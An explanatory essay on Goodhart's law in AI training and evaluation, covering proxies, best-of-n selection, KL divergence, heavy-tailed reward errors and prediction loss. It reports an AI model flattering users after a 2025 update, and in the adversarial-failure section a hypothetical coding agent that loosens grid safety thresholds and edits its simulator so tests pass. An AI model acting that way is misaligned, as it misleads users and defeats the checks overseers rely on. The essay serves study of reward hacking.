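# When a single metric can guide AI training and evaluation, and when it fails

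## What it means to guide training and evaluation by one number

AI developers use numbers to guide much of their work. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, contains billions of adjustable values, and training changes those values to raise or lower some number. After training, developers compare models by other numbers, such as the share of maths problems a model solves or the share of users who prefer its answers. A *metric* is a rule that turns a model's behaviour into one number. Some metrics have guided AI development well for years, while others rose as the thing they were meant to measure got worse. The difference depends partly on how developers use the metric.

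In April 2025 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had to decide whether to release an updated version of its model GPT-4o. As OpenAI recounted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff tested the update on maths, coding, chat and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. So did the results of an A/B test, which gave the update to a small number of users and compared the two versions on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and patterns of use. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but this was an impression rather than a score. OpenAI released the update, saw within days that it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, and went back to the earlier version.

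OpenAI wanted an assistant that serves its users better. That is the *target quality*, the thing developers want, whether or not anyone can measure it. Nobody can measure directly how well an assistant serves its users, so the company relied on *proxies*, metrics that stand in for the target quality. OpenAI calls its test sets "a proxy for how useful our model is". Other metrics measure the target quality itself, such as response time when a team wants answers within 100 milliseconds.

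A proxy can be measured accurately and still miss its target, even before anyone optimizes for it. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018), a handbook for engineering teams, describes a cat detector that does well on pictures from websites but poorly in a phone app, because the app's users upload blurrier and darker photos. Google's *Measuring success*, a guide for developers, describes a hypothetical model that predicts with 95% quality which customers are about to leave. The company tries it on a small sample of users, and more customers leave than before. One possible explanation is that the model predicts departures at most seven days ahead, too late for an offer that might keep the customer.

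### Three uses of a metric

Developers can use a single number, such as the rate at which users click thumbs-up in the OpenAI case, in three ways. They can make it a *training objective*, so that training changes the model to raise the rate. OpenAI did something like this for the April update when it added a reward computed from users' clicks. Developers can also make the number a *selection rule* and pick whichever finished model has the higher rate, as in the A/B test. Or they can treat it as a *reading*, which someone records but nobody acts on. OpenAI's checks for deception and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) were close to readings, since the company used them more to track progress than to block a launch.

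Machine learning has a similar division for data. Engineers run the learning algorithm on a training set, use a development set to tune the system and choose between versions, and evaluate the result on a test set. In Ng's definition, they base no decisions about the system on the test set. If the development and test sets come from the same source and a system does well on the development set but not on the test set, the team knows it has fitted its choices too closely to the development set.

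A metric that works for monitoring a model can fail as a training objective. Suppose that 99 of every 100 answers from an assistant are plain, and that users give 60% of them a thumbs-up, usually because the answer helped. The remaining answer flatters the user and gets a thumbs-up 90% of the time, whether it helped or not. The overall rate is 60.3%. This rate is useful for monitoring because flattery raises it by only 0.3 points, so a drop to 50% next month would probably mean that the answers had become less helpful. If the same rate becomes the training objective, training will make flattery more common, because flattering answers get a thumbs-up more often than plain ones. A model that always flatters scores 90%, but that score is no longer a good measure of helpfulness. The rate was linked to helpfulness in the original mix of answers, and training changed that mix.

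Using a metric to choose between two finished models is less risky than training on it, provided it played no part in training them. There are only two options, and neither was trained to score well on it. The risk grows with the number of candidates, because a team that tries thousands of variants and keeps the top scorer is optimizing heavily for the score. It also grows when the metric has already been used in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the update, not the clicks alone, had combined to cause the trouble. But user clicks contributed to the reward and then helped decide the release, so anything in the update that drew clicks without helping people could pass both training and the release decision.

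### How developers build a language model

In the first stage, *pretraining*, the model works through a very large body of text and at every point assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training aims to lower the *pretraining loss*, the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model assigned that token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred.

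A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question, so developers next *fine-tune* it on examples. OpenAI uses a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some generated by existing models. The number that guides training is again a prediction loss, now computed on the tokens of those responses.

The next stage is *reinforcement learning*. The model writes its own responses to a prompt, each response receives a rating called the *reward*, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The reward may come from a program that checks the answer or from a *reward model*, a second model trained on human comparisons to predict which response people would prefer. OpenAI combines several signals, which measure whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules of behaviour,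 and whether users like it. Both the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the result. The company believes that the April changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

In pretraining and fine-tuning, the text is fixed, and the model can only match it more or less closely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the text that is scored, so training can reach any response that scores well, including responses that nobody had in mind when designing the reward.

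### Optimisation pressure, best-of-n and KL divergence

*Optimisation pressure* is how hard training or selection pushes a metric upward. The simplest way to apply it is *best-of-n*, in which developers draw n responses to the same prompt and keep the one that scores highest, without changing the model.

The assistant from the earlier example flatters in one answer out of a hundred. If the scorer always ranks a flattering answer above a plain one, the user gets flattery 1% of the time with a single draw, about 10% with the best of ten, 63% with the best of a hundred, and almost always with the best of a thousand. The model and the scorer stay the same throughout, and only the selection pressure changes as more answers are drawn.

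That scorer is bad by construction. With real scorers, some optimization pressure often helps. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web. Keeping the highest-scoring of four answers significantly increased how often people preferred WebGPT's answers. The best of 64 outperformed a version trained with reinforcement learning, though perhaps partly because 64 attempts could browse many more websites.

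Reinforcement learning has no n, so researchers need a scale that covers both methods. They use *KL divergence*, which measures how far a model's distribution of outputs has moved from its starting point. To estimate it, they sample many responses from the new model, divide each response's probability under the new model by its probability under the old one, and average the logarithms of these ratios. Natural logarithms give the result in nats. If someone keeps only the original model's answers that fall in some fixed set, the KL divergence is the negative log of the chance that an answer falls in that set. Keeping a quarter of the answers gives 1.4 nats, and keeping one in 370 gives 5.9.

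For best-of-n the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

and the derivation is short. Line up all possible answers from the lowest score to the highest and give each its percentile u, between 0 and 1. For a single draw every percentile is equally likely. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of the best draw at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹, where before it was 1. The log of that ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u, and over best-of-n draws log u averages −1/n. At n = 10 the formula gives 2.30 − 0.90, or about 1.4 nats. At n = 1,000 it gives about 5.9. A hundred times as many samples buys only 4.5 nats more.

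Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with only two possible answers, equally likely, one better than the other. As n increases, the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats. The formula is nearly right when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice in n draws, which is a safe assumption for most long answers but not for "yes" or "no". They also showed that the best of n can outscore a fresh single answer at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 91% at n = 10 and 99.9% at n = 1,000, so most of the possible gain by that measure comes at small n.

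Reinforcement learning can move a model much further than best-of-n. In tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach a KL divergence of about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to get that far. At small divergences, however, best-of-n produces more improvement per nat, so KL divergence measures how far a model has moved but not how much it has improved. Developers also use KL divergence to limit how far a model moves during training. A common form of reinforcement learning maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence, where a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

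### Goodhart's law

The usual name for what goes wrong under pressure comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, which they could not set directly, so they began to set targets for the quantity of money. There are several ways to count money, and each country tended to pick the count that had so far moved most steadily with incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. *Goodhart’s law* (2018), an unsigned text on a central-banking blog, is evidently the recollection of the British economist Charles Goodhart, who worked for many years at the Bank of England. He found it remarkable that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for exactly the counts that the banks had chosen as targets. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 could explain a general loosening, but hardly that pattern. (Some of it may have been luck running out. Whoever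 picks the best past fit from several candidates picks some chance along with it.)

At a conference in Sydney, Goodhart remarked that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He reportedly meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. The wording most engineers know comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *'Improving ratings'*, her 1997 paper on the audit of British universities, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is harsher than Goodhart's, which claimed only a tendency. His is more useful to AI developers, who need to know which metrics break and how soon.

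A metric can stop predicting the outcome it stands for even when nobody cheats. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart’s Law?*, imagines policymakers who notice that sales of wedding rings predict births and restrict those sales to slow population growth. Couples marry and have children anyway, because ring sales predicted births without causing them.

People can also game a number on purpose. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) analyse a statistician who fits a prediction model to honest past data, publishes it, and then applies it to people who can alter their own data at a cost. In one simple case, each person shifts each input by the model's weight on it divided by the cost of shifting it. This makes the prediction too high by the sum of each squared weight divided by the cost for that input. The error is therefore smaller when inputs are more costly to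 fake, and a statistician who knows the costs can subtract it.

Training a language model on a score makes high-scoring responses more common, so if flattery scores well, the model will flatter more often without anyone intending it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) invoke Goodhart's law in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* because a reward model is an imperfect proxy, and optimizing its score too much can reduce true performance.

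### Why engineers still want one number

Engineers know about Goodhart's law but still ask for a single number, mostly because working without one is slow. Ng gives the example of two classifiers, programs that sort pictures into cats and non-cats. Classifier A has 95% precision (the share of pictures it labels as cats that really are cats) and 90% recall (the share of all the cats that it finds). Classifier B has 98% precision and 85% recall. A team could argue for a week about which is better. The F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall, is 92.4% for A and 91.0% for B, so a team using it would choose A. Google also advises teams to agree on one metric, because different metrics favour different models.

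The argument ends because the team settled it when it chose the formula. If the team had instead used a simple weighted average with more than five eighths of the weight on precision, B would have won. With a single number, the dispute about what matters happens earlier, when it takes less effort to have but is also easier to skip.

A single number also permits automatic search. A program can try a thousand settings overnight and keep the best only if it can rank them without human judgment, and reinforcement learning relies on the same kind of automatic scoring at every update. A single number also lets engineers compare small experiments, whose effects are often too slight to notice by reading outputs. A development set of 100 examples is too small to distinguish 90.0% accuracy from 90.1%, and Ng reckons that 10,000 give a good chance of doing so. That seems optimistic, since the sampling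 error on 10,000 examples is about 0.3 points, though testing both models on the same examples removes some of the noise. Still, a panel of readers would not detect a difference that small, and much of the progress in machine learning comes from adding up many such differences.

Ng and Google both combine the single number with minimum standards that a model has to meet on other qualities. OpenAI came to a similar view after April 2025, when it followed the scores over an objection from its testers that no metric captured. It committed to blocking future launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative judgements of a model's behaviour, even when the A/B results look good.

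## When selecting on an imperfect measure helps and when it harms

When a team ranks a thousand candidates by one metric, how misleading the ranking is depends on how the metric's errors are distributed and whether they are related to the target quality. These two factors also affect whether the team could end up worse off than if it had chosen at random.

### Independent normal noise

Suppose that a metric M equals the target quality T plus an error X, where T and X are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) centred on zero. The metric is then as likely to overrate a good candidate as a bad one. Someone draws several candidates, which might be answers, training runs or finished models, and keeps the one with the highest M.

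To find out how good the winner is, write the target as T = kM + R and choose k so that the remainder R is uncorrelated with M. The covariance of T and M is Var(T), because X has nothing to do with T, and the variance of M is Var(T) + Var(X). This gives

k = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(X))

In this setting, uncorrelated variables are also independent, so R averages zero at every score. Candidates that score m therefore have an average target quality of k × m.

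If both variances are 1, k is one half. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the standard deviation of M is √2, so the best of 100 candidates scores about 3.5 on the metric and about 1.8 on the target. Selecting directly on the target would give 2.5. Still, the winner is worse than an average candidate, which is at 0, only about one time in a hundred. The best of 1,000 scores 4.6 on the metric and averages 2.3 on the target. With noise of this kind, more selection always helps, though by less and less.

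The value of k depends on the candidates as well as the metric. When a team compares models of very different quality, Var(T) is large and the noise has little effect. Once all the candidates are good, the target varies less but the noise stays the same. If the target has a quarter of the error's variance, k drops to 0.2, and the best of 100 scores 2.8 with an average target of only 0.56.

Selection also makes the metric worse at ranking the candidates that remain. With equal variances, the correlation between metric and target is 0.71 across all candidates but about 0.30 within the top 1%. By Strathern's standard the metric is largely no longer a good measure, yet choosing the highest score is still the right policy. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case benign because the target keeps improving as the correlation goes to zero. The decline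 is slow. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calculates that the correlation holds up until a team keeps only the top fraction of roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε is the error's standard deviation divided by the target's. If ε is one quarter, that fraction is about one in 3,000.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Normal distributions make extreme values very rare, so a high total is far more likely to come from two moderately large numbers than from one enormous number. With unit variances, the density of a total of 10 made from two fives is proportional to e⁻²⁵, compared with e⁻⁵⁰ for a ten and a zero. So in the normal case, however high the score, we should expect part of it to come from the target.

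A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If the target is still normal with variance 1, but the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, candidates that score 4 have an average target of about 1.4. Beyond a score of about 4, selecting for higher scores selects for larger errors, and the average target falls to 1.1 at a score of 5, 0.4 at 10, and 0.04 at 100. An error above 10 occurs once in a thousand draws, while a target above 5 occurs less than once in three million, so a score of 10 nearly always comes from an ordinary target and a very large error.

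El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved results of this kind for several pairs of distributions, nearly always assuming that error and target are independent. If the target is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the selected candidates' average target value rises and then stays flat as selection gets stricter, which they call a weak Goodhart's law. If the error follows a power law instead, the average rises and then falls, and among the top candidates a higher score goes with a lower target value, which they call the strong form. They estimate that in the strong form, a metric that correlates 0.9 with the target becomes counterproductive once a team keeps much less than the top half of candidates. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is about the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

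Those thresholds apply to only one pairing of distributions. In another example, El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the target a power law too, with a thinner tail than the error's and an ε of 1/256, and the trouble began only around the top one in four million candidates. If the target has the heavier tail, the correlation between the metric and the target among the top candidates approaches 1. A crude metric can therefore work very well in a search where a few candidates are vastly better than the rest, because those differences are much larger than the metric's errors.

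Even the strong form does limited damage when the error is independent of the target. The average target value falls back to that of an unselected candidate but no lower, so the team loses its earlier gains but does no worse on average than picking at random. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors, provided that the target's tail is sufficiently thinner than the error's.

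### Errors that depend on the target

When a measure's error is not independent of the target, selecting on that measure can leave a team worse off than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the target, so routine checks of bias and spread would not detect a problem. But extreme errors are more common among worse candidates, and as selection gets stricter, the average target value of the selected candidates falls without limit.

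Majka and El-Mhamdi set out to remove the independence assumption and study two cases. In the normal case, the target has variance a, the error has variance b, and their covariance is c. The average target then rises by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) for each point on the metric, which equals the earlier k when c is zero. They assume that a is larger than b. Without that assumption, selection can do harm. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point on the metric lowers the average target by a quarter of a point. But a + c is also the covariance between metric and target, so this metric would have been negatively correlated with the target from the start, and anyone who checked would have noticed. For jointly normal variables, a positive correlation among ordinary candidates guarantees that selection helps.

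Selection can do more harm when the error has a lighter tail. In one example, the error follows a power law, and large errors occur mainly when the target is close to its minimum of zero. At a threshold ten times the smallest possible error, the average target is about a hundredth of its unselected value for one tail setting and about a thousandth for a lighter tail. The lighter tail does more harm because an equally large error requires an even lower target. A developer therefore needs to know more than how heavy the tails are to tell whether selection will help.

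When the error depends on the target, selection can fail even if both have light tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example with a normally distributed target. The metric adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for candidates whose target lies between −1 and 1, and scores everyone else exactly. Very high scores then come almost entirely from candidates in that range, because a mediocre candidate with a large positive error is far more common than an excellent candidate. Kwa and colleagues say the average target approaches 0 as selection gets stronger. The limit should be 1, because a higher target within the range still makes a very high score more likely, but they are right that stronger selection eventually stops improving the average target.

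The proofs cover the following cases.

| Source | Target | Error | Independent? | Average target under ever harder selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Normal | Normal | Yes | Keeps rising |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Even between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Yes | Rises, then stays flat |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Even between 0 and 1 | Power law | Yes | Rises, then returns to the unselected average |
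| Kwa and colleagues | Finite average, much thinner tail than the error | Heavy-tailed, with a regularity condition | Yes | Returns to the unselected average |
| Kwa and colleagues | No upper limit | Tail thinner than any exponential | Yes | Rises without limit |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi | Normal | Normal, with smaller variance | No | Keeps rising |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi | Exponential | Power law, largest when the target is low | No | Falls to its minimum |
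| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | No lower limit | Power law, heaviest for the worst targets | No | Falls without limit |

This kind of dependence can arise in ordinary systems. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it shows. The metric was the user's satisfaction in a test model that underestimated the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the metric had a correlation of 0.8 with the target, the user's true satisfaction, which most teams would welcome. Yet the version with the highest metric achieved a true satisfaction of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version.

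### Heavy-tailed reward under a KL limit

Developers add a KL penalty in reinforcement learning in the hope that a model which stays close to its starting point cannot go far wrong. Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope fails if the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model. In that case, for any average reward, however high, and any KL divergence, however small, some model achieves that reward while staying within that divergence of the starting model.

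Suppose that the starting model's answers earn a reward above t with probability 1/t³, and that we change the model only so that one answer in every thousand earns more than 10,000. The average reward rises by more than 10, while the divergence from the starting model is roughly 0.001 × ln(0.001/10⁻¹²), or about 0.02 nats. If instead one answer in 100,000 earns more than a million, the average still rises by more than 10 and the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. With a normally distributed reward, raising the average by 10 standard deviations requires a divergence of at least 50 nats.

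This argument does not require error and target to be independent. If the target itself is light-tailed, a tiny divergence can barely change its average, so users of the altered model get almost exactly what they had before, even though the reward is far higher. The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together in ordinary training, and they note that bounding the reward prevents the problem. Bounding has a drawback when the target really is heavy-tailed. A trading system with clipped rewards, for example, is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

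They also prove that if the target and error are independent and both light-tailed, and the target has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty makes the target rise without limit.

To see which case applies in practice, they examined two openly available reward models. The rewards for text written by a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, though one test on random strings of tokens was ambiguous. They then searched for token strings with unusually high rewards. A model that used the best of these in 1% of its answers would diverge by 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of reward, so this search did not find the very large rewards that their theorem requires.

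Gao and colleagues saw true performance fall when they optimised reward models too far. If the models' errors are light-tailed, heavy tails cannot explain that fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of true quality, and that text the reward model overrates also tends to be text that people dislike. They leave open the possibility that the OpenAI reward models Gao and colleagues used had heavier-tailed errors.

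### Four kinds of failure

The models so far represent error as a random quantity without specifying its source. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) classifies failures by mechanism.

In *regressional* failure, the measure has normal noise, so choosing the highest score also chooses favourable errors. If a team tests 100 saved versions of a model on a small set of questions and reports the best score, that version will usually score lower when the team tests it again. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact metric.

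In an *extremal* failure, a relationship that held among ordinary cases no longer holds among extreme ones. The rule behind the metric may have been too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or conditions may change, as when the wind exceeds the speed a gauge was built for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal failure to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and says extremal failure is harder to anticipate. The strings that Kwa and colleagues found are a mild example. A search assembled them purely for their reward, and the chat model would practically never write them. The best string scored 2.24, while the model's average answer scored 0.33.

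*Causal* failure occurs when someone changes the metric in a way that does not change the target. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length, which correlates with quality without causing it, because informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model may therefore learn to score longer answers higher, and optimising against that model then produces longer answers that are no better.

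*Adversarial* failure requires another agent with aims of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant's standard case is the bounty that British authorities in India supposedly offered for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe a hypothetical AI case in which a coding agent runs an electricity grid's software and earns reward for avoiding outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. They liken this to recent reports of agents that altered software tests to improve their benchmark results. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to use such strategies, and warned that the curves they measured might not hold for models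 that could.

The post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" covers too much and that "regressional" is not what the original law was about. The second objection seems fair, since Goodhart described a statistical relationship collapsing, which doesn't happen in the normal-noise case. The categories are still useful because they call for different remedies. A fresh, independent measurement corrects the inflated score of a lucky winner but doesn't help against an agent that can edit the simulator.

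### Qualities that the metric leaves out

A noise-free metric can still fail because it covers only part of the target. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991 with a model of a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If work on one task makes work on another harder, payment for the measured task draws effort away from the rest. When the unmeasured task is essential and the worker would do some of it unprompted, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage that doesn't depend on any measurement.

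A language model's answers have limited room. Suppose an answer has ten sentences, each of which either makes a claim or gives evidence for one, and its value is the number of claims times the number of evidence sentences. The metric counts claims without error. An answer with two claims and eight evidence sentences has a value of 16. Training for more claims helps at first, raising the value to 25 at five claims and five evidence sentences. After that the value falls, to 9 at nine claims and zero at ten, even though the metric keeps rising.

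Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, the target increases with each of several attributes, the proxy counts only some of them, and the attributes compete for limited shared resources. Under suitable conditions, optimising the proxy indefinitely drives the omitted attributes as low as they can go, and the target falls with them. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes the result as formalising the intuition that leaving out some aspects of human preferences can prove catastrophic when an AI uses resources optimally.

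The theorem depends on competition for resources. An untrained or badly trained system has slack: it can improve on the listed attributes without giving anything up, and some changes improve both listed and unlisted attributes. This could explain why incomplete metrics often work well for a long time. They become dangerous when the slack runs out, and people can't tell from the metric when that happens. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the outcome improves if people can revise the proxy during optimisation.

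Some proxies might be safe under any amount of optimization pressure. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues call a proxy *unhackable* if no change in behaviour can raise its expected value while lowering the expected true reward. This is hard to achieve, and even a proxy that ranks every answer correctly can fail. Suppose three possible answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the proxy scores them 0, 1 and 3. A system that must always give the same answer cannot hack this proxy, because the ranking is correct. A language model, however, chooses among answers at random with certain probabilities. If it switches from always giving the middle answer to giving the worst answer 55% of the time and the best 45%, the expected proxy score rises from 1 to 1.35 while the expected true reward falls from 1 to 0.9.

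Expected rewards are weighted averages, so unless the proxy is the true reward up to a shift and a positive scale factor, some change in the weights will raise one average and lower the other. Skalse and colleagues show that over all randomised policies the only other exceptions are trivial, such as a proxy that gives everything the same score. When only a finite number of policies are possible, useful unhackable proxies do exist. This finite case includes a team choosing among five finished models, but not one training a model by reinforcement learning. Calling a proxy hackable means only that some change in policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. Training may not find that change, and the loss may be small.

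### Crude objectives and capable agents

Marklund and colleagues consider *consequentialist* objectives, which reward outcomes regardless of how an agent brought them about. They claim that a crude objective of this kind is useful when a limited agent pursues it but disastrous when a very capable agent does.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two agents. An agent that knows nothing about its environment, such as a robot controlled by an untrained network, falls over and leaves the world as it was. A supremely capable agent that maximises an arbitrary objective rearranges the world to suit that objective, and almost no arrangement of the world is good for people. They set their safety threshold between the values of these two outcomes, so a catastrophe is worse than having an agent that does nothing useful.

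The main theorem gives a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences a proxy must contain for the average result to stay above the threshold. The bound is the product of two factors. The first grows as good outcomes become rarer among all outcomes, and the second is one divided by *attainability*, the chance that a capable agent aiming for a particular outcome could bring it about. Attainability matters because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so the proxy has to rank a long list of alternatives correctly.

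Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where the best outcome is 1, the result of pursuing an arbitrary objective is worth 0.01 (after a small allowance for its variation), and attainability is one in a billion. The bound is then about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. That is small compared with the text used in pretraining, but a human choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so getting this much information from comparisons alone would take billions of them. Marklund and colleagues suggest the requirement could be much larger, because specifying one outcome might take terabytes and a proxy might need millions or billions of outcomes. The conclusion depends on both factors, and nobody has measured either for a real system.

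The theorem also depends on strong assumptions. It treats the value of each outcome as independent of every other, so knowing that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups and knowledge carries over perfectly within a group. They argue that the bound stays large if all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable. This seems doubtful for broad groups. "The grid runs much as it did last year" covers countless detailed histories, some of which are almost always attainable. If a group like that counts as one outcome, its attainability is close to 1 and the bound nearly vanishes.

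The agent in the theorem also knows its environment and maximises the proxy exactly. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that no trained model satisfies its objective exactly, because models have finite capacity, training data are limited and optimisation stops early. They see this as a further danger because it adds a gap between what developers intend and what they get, but it also means that the theorem's perfect maximiser differs from any model that people train. Marklund and colleagues themselves observe that a model whose parameters are fixed after training is not explicitly optimising an objective when people use it. The designer in their formal model sets the proxy once, before the agent learns about the world, whereas developers can watch what a system does and change its reward.

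Marklund and colleagues call the favourable half of the argument Goldilocks' Law. It needs fewer assumptions than the other half but also establishes less. They limit an agent with the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence that developers use in reinforcement learning. They prove that, however small the amount of information about preferences, some proxy containing no more than that amount lets the agent do better than an uninformed one at some degree of pressure. The theorem does not show whether a given proxy has a safe range of pressure or where that range ends.

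Maier and colleagues argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They are right that nobody can derive it from theory, since it depends on errors that nobody has yet seen. But a team can pause at intervals and check the target by slower and better means, which works if the decline is gradual and the damage reversible. Their argument is therefore strongest for systems that could do irreversible harm or interfere with the checks.

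### Conditions for relying on one metric

These models suggest several conditions under which a single metric should be safe to optimise. These conditions are hypotheses, because the proofs concern idealised distributions and agents, and real metrics may fail for other reasons.

1. The candidates differ more in the target quality than in the metric's error. A metric should therefore lose its usefulness as candidates become more alike, even if nobody games it.
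2. Large errors are rare, and they do not fall mainly on bad candidates. A good overall correlation is weak evidence of this, as the recommender simulation showed. The highest-scoring outputs need a separate check.
3. The metric includes every quality that competes with it for the same resources, or else the system still has enough slack to improve without sacrificing the others.
4. Optimisation stays within the range of behaviour where people have compared the metric with the target. More accurate metrics should tolerate more pressure.
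5. The system cannot raise its score by altering the test, the scorer or the data that feed them. This condition becomes harder to meet as systems become more capable, so a metric that passed with one generation of models may fail with the next.

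## Prediction loss in pretraining

Few metrics meet these conditions as well as the pretraining loss. Training lowers it over billions or trillions of tokens, and the text the model is predicting does not change in response. Its weakness is that a model that predicts text well may not do other things well.

### Computing the loss

Suppose a text that the developers held out of training contains the sentence "The kettle began to boil." After "The kettle", a model gives the token "began" a probability of 0.1. It then gives "to" 0.8, "boil" 0.5 and the full stop 0.25. The negative logarithms are 2.30, 0.22, 0.69 and 1.39, and their average, 1.15 nats, is the model's loss, or *cross-entropy*, on these four tokens.

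*Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 3.16. The loss is the same as if the model were choosing among 3.16 equally likely tokens at each step. Spreading probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 50,000. Loss and perplexity rank models in the same order, and a drop of 0.1 nats in the loss cuts the perplexity by about 10%.

Models split text into tokens differently, and longer tokens mean fewer but harder predictions, so loss per token is not comparable between models. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes. The four tokens above have a total loss of 4.61 nats, or 6.64 bits, and take up 15 bytes including spaces, so the loss is 0.44 bits per byte.

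### Why the loss is hard to game

At some point in a text, suppose that the next word is "yes" in 70% of similar passages and "no" in the other 30%. A model that gives "yes" a probability q has an expected loss of

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

If an event has a 0.7 probability of happening and a forecaster gives it probability q, the expected log loss is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). This is 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.61 at q = 0.7, 0.76 at q = 0.9 and 1.39 at q = 0.99. Both overconfidence and excessive caution raise the expected loss. Log loss is a *strictly proper* scoring rule, which means that the expected score is best only when the forecaster reports the true probabilities.

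For any number of possible tokens, the expected loss is lowest only when the model reports the true probabilities. If the true probabilities are p and the model reports q, the expected loss is the entropy of p, which the model cannot change, plus the KL divergence of p from q. Since ln x is never greater than x − 1, and equals it only at x = 1, the average of ln(q/p) under p is at most the sum of q minus the sum of p, which is zero. The divergence is the negative of that average, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p.

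Other plausible rules lack this property. If training rewarded the average probability assigned to the correct word instead of its logarithm, the expected reward in the example would be 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). That is highest at q = 1, so the model would do best by assigning a probability of 1 to something that happens 70% of the time.

Prediction loss also doesn't depend on a grader's judgment. The next token in a held-out text is already fixed, so a model can't lower its loss through style or flattery, or by producing unusual outputs that a grader would score unreliably.

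Low prediction loss is evidence of general learning only on text the model has not seen in training, because a model can predict a memorised passage well without having learned anything general. Unlike a perfect predictor, a real model also has limited capacity and has to be wrong somewhere. Training reduces the errors that add most to the average loss, which favours common patterns over rare ones, regardless of which matter more to people.

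### Scaling laws and the case of Chinchilla

Developers can usually afford to train a very large model only once, so they want to know its loss in advance. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls predictably as model size increases, over many orders of magnitude. They advised developers with ten times the computing budget to make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. Many of the large models that followed had hundreds of billions of parameters (adjustable values) but were trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

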